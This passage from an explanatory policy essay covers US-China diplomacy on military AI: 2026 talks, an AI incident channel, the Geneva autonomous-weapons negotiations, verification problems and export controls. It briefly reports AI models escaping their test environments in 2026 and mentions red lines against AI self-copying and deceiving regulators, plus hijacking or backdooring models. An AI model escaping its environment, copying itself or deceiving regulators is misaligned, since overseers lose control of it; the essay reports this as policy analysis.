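| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | Yes | No |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

None of these is legally binding. The US-drafted declaration bears most directly on testing. States that endorse it agree to test military AI for its intended uses throughout its life, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is hard to reconcile with the testing commitment, because it lists testing among the areas where the Pentagon must remove "blockers".

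A government's endorsements don't closely track how far it has integrated military and civilian AI. China endorsed the 2023 call to action and declined the 2024 blueprint, although its fusion policy had not visibly changed in between. The United States stopped endorsing after the Pentagon signed its first large contracts for frontier models, but also after the presidency passed to Trump, who dislikes international AI rules of any kind. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

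The two governments have found it easier to agree about civilian AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risks, and Siddiqui and colleagues point out that China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on safe AI in 2024. The resolution covers only non-military systems, but the distinction between military and non-military systems means less when a PLA unit and a hospital can both run the same DeepSeek model.

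### Official talks in 2026

Officials from the two countries held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The next talks grew out of trade negotiations. On September 24, 2026, He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, said the two countries' trade teams had just held their first dialogue on AI during an eighth round of trade talks in the United States.

During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments turned this into a standing dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which give the dialogue different names. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the administration's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could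 matter if "super intelligence" came to mean only the most advanced systems, since a drone's targeting software might then fall outside the talks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own meeting that month.

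The incident channel is the more promising part, because the two governments might have used it in 2026 for incidents such as the escapes of OpenAI's models and Kimi K3 from their test environments. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) finds nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

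Reports of military AI failures are the least likely to reach the AI safety channel, because the civilians running it could pass on only what their own armed forces chose to share about models on closed networks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might be a better route for that information.

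After Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced the agreement on human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, which is a much broader promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

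The effect of Bessent's promise depends on what "involved" means. If an officer ordered 500 drones into an area and each drone then picked its own target, the operation would satisfy the narrower version of the promise because a human launched it, even though software chose everyone who was killed. Both armed forces want to use swarms, and the agreement would restrain them only if it required a human decision closer to each strike.

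### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a conference in Geneva agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons. It was a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. All 128 parties must approve any decision. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

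A clear majority had wanted a stronger text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft was weakened over the last two days. Delegates began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night they were discussing an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three, after Russian objections, both were gone.

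The United States resisted a binding treaty and wanted to leave controls largely to individual states, under the existing laws of war. Accounts differ on how obstructive it was. Løvold, writing for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both Washington and Moscow. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, diplomats accused Russia of filibustering while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. Both accounts could be right if the Americans were seeking a weak text in good faith.

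China expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. In a 2022 paper for the same convention, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it kills, no human can intervene at any point, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it can evolve beyond what its makers expected. If a weapon needed all five to qualify, a drone that a soldier could recall would be lawful, and the PLA would give up very little, although China's position sounds more restrained than the American one.

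The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows one way American integration makes restraint harder. The Pentagon argued that limits on weapons should come from the law rather than a supplier's contract, while the US government resisted new law in Geneva. An American developer that wants a limit on autonomous weapons would have to get it from Congress. But even if Anthropic's ban had survived, it would not have reassured Beijing much, because the Pentagon could have switched to a supplier with looser terms.

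Military-civil integration poorly explains the overall outcome in Geneva, because Russia objected most strongly and its commercial AI industry is far smaller than China's or America's.

### Why neither side can check

Software is harder for arms inspectors to check than missiles, which are large, few and hard to move secretly. If China and the United States promised that a human would approve every target, an engineer might be able to remove the approval step by changing a single setting soon after the inspectors left. To check that the promise was kept, inspectors would need tamper-proof records of every strike, which would also reveal how each military fights.

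Inspecting the AI model inside a weapon could also expose the company that built it. An inspector who could copy an American frontier model would obtain a product worth billions of dollars. Letting the inspector only ask the model questions would be safer, but it would help a rival find ways to hijack it that might also work on the version banks and hospitals use. If each army developed its AI in its own laboratories, it could let inspectors examine a model without exposing any company, but integration removes that option in both countries.

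The burden falls more heavily on the United States because its best models are closed. American testers can already examine the open-weight models that PLA contractors install, though not the contractors' modified versions. Chinese testers can query the public version of Claude but not the one on the Pentagon's classified networks. Inspecting the PLA's AI suppliers would still be hard because there are so many of them.

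Even the makers of military AI may be unable to vouch for how armies use it, as Anthropic was with Claude Gov.

Computing power is easier to check than software, since large data centers are visible in satellite images and use a lot of electricity. But counting chips can't show whether a data center was used to train a translation model or a targeting model. Finding out would require examining the work of all its customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the military.

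Military-civil integration also has a benefit, because Chinese and American specialists can now study each other's commercial models and learn a good deal about the faults that military versions probably share. When armies relied on secret laboratories, a rival knew almost nothing about how their systems failed. Studying commercial models helps specialists predict accidents, but not whether the other side will show restraint.

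Inspections could also do harm if they revealed how capable each side was, since in the race models such knowledge can make a close race riskier. An ideal inspection would prove that a state had kept a promise and disclose nothing else.

### Policies built on the fusion claim

In October 2018 Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, said that China's military would almost certainly get any technology that China could access and its officials thought militarily useful. On this view, no Chinese university or company can safely be treated as civilian. The available measurements give little support to such a broad claim, since they put China well behind the United States in military-civil integration.

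The claim nevertheless fits the policies that followed. In April 2020 the Commerce Department ended an exception that had let American firms export some sensitive goods to civilian users in China without a license, citing the growing integration of civilian and military technology. Researchers at Georgetown estimated in 2021 that Trump's visa order of May 2020 would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began American graduate programs in science and engineering each year.

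Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centers, which the older export controls did not prevent. The latest measure, a rule the Commerce Department announced in November 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

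The case for such measures holds even if fusion is not seamless, as long as some technology leaks and nobody can take it back. The PLA has asked in public notices for Nvidia chips that it is not legally allowed to buy, and a military institute could rent computing time through a civilian firm without the data center's owner knowing. Ford's claim is also almost literally true of open-weight models, including any that a Chinese company trains on rented chips.

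American officials don't treat the claim that every useful technology reaches the PLA as literally true either. Bessent said in November that China could still buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under license. Officials who believed the claim would not license the chip. The government is evidently weighing the military risk against other interests, which is sensible, but it weakens the argument for barring a student because of a university's connections.

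These policies can reduce contact between people working on AI safety in the two countries. The visa order exempts fields that would not help China's fusion strategy, but AI is unlikely to be exempt. Consular officers could therefore deny a visa to a student who works on making models decline requests for biological weapons as readily as to one who works on missile guidance. China is also not in the network of government AI safety institutes that the United States convened in November 2024, so the officials who test models in the two countries have no regular forum of that kind.

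There is little evidence that contact has fallen. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues find that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cover at most the first two and a half years of the visa order and miss the period when frontier models became a military product. The figures show that the order did not quickly end collaboration, but not how many papers it prevented.

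Official talks have also continued despite the restrictions. The incident channel and the dialogue both came after years of tightening chip controls, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI.

### What rivals could share

Some safety research would also improve a rival's weapons. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. This makes the model both better behaved and more useful, so sharing an improvement to the technique could strengthen the other side's military AI.

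Cooperating on other topics, such as tests for knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons, can expose secrets. Sharing software or laboratories would also give either side a chance to plant a backdoor in them.

Bucknall and colleagues consider two areas more suitable. One is research on verification, meaning ways to prove that a developer or state has done what it promised. The other is protocols, or agreed procedures. A testing protocol might specify how many attempts a tester should make, who should run the test and how to report the result, without including any dangerous questions. Bessent's "best practices" for testing before release sound like this kind of exchange. But each side could contribute only a limited amount for now, because the main American cyber benchmark is classified and China's compulsory assessment doesn't test for catastrophic risks, although the Shanghai AI Laboratory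 has published methods for doing so.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared Chinese and American documents to find where the two countries already agree. Their views overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy, and the areas of agreement included transparency to users and system reliability. The documents date from before Trump's return to office, and several of the American ideas came from a Biden order that Trump has since revoked.

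Reliability looks like an obvious subject for talks because PLA writers and American testers have similar complaints about it, but it is also the subject where help would most directly improve a rival's weapons. A government might still want to help with one narrow part of it, preventing errors that could start a war neither side wants. For example, Washington has good reason to prefer that Chinese software doesn't mistake an airliner for a bomber.

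Scientists in China and the United States have gone further than their governments in agreeing on limits for AI. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series, researchers from both countries agreed on "red lines" that include AI copying itself without permission and AI deceiving regulators. They could agree partly because they were not making commitments on behalf of any military.

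The nuclear precedents mostly support limited sharing. The United States shared its early weapon locks with the Soviet Union, but when China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused. The locks had become more sophisticated by then, and the administration feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American weapon design. AI safeguards may also become harder to share as they grow more sophisticated, which is an argument for sharing the simple ones early.

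Nuclear testing offers a precedent for verification. For years the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure each other's underground tests, which held up a 1974 treaty limiting their size. In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada, without either side learning how the other's bombs worked. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

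The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 used a similar idea. Countries could fly over one another's territory, but only with agreed sensors of limited resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own. Military AI would need something comparable, such as a way for an inspector who cannot see the model or the target to confirm that a human approved a strike. The treaty also shows that such agreements can break down, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia followed a year later.
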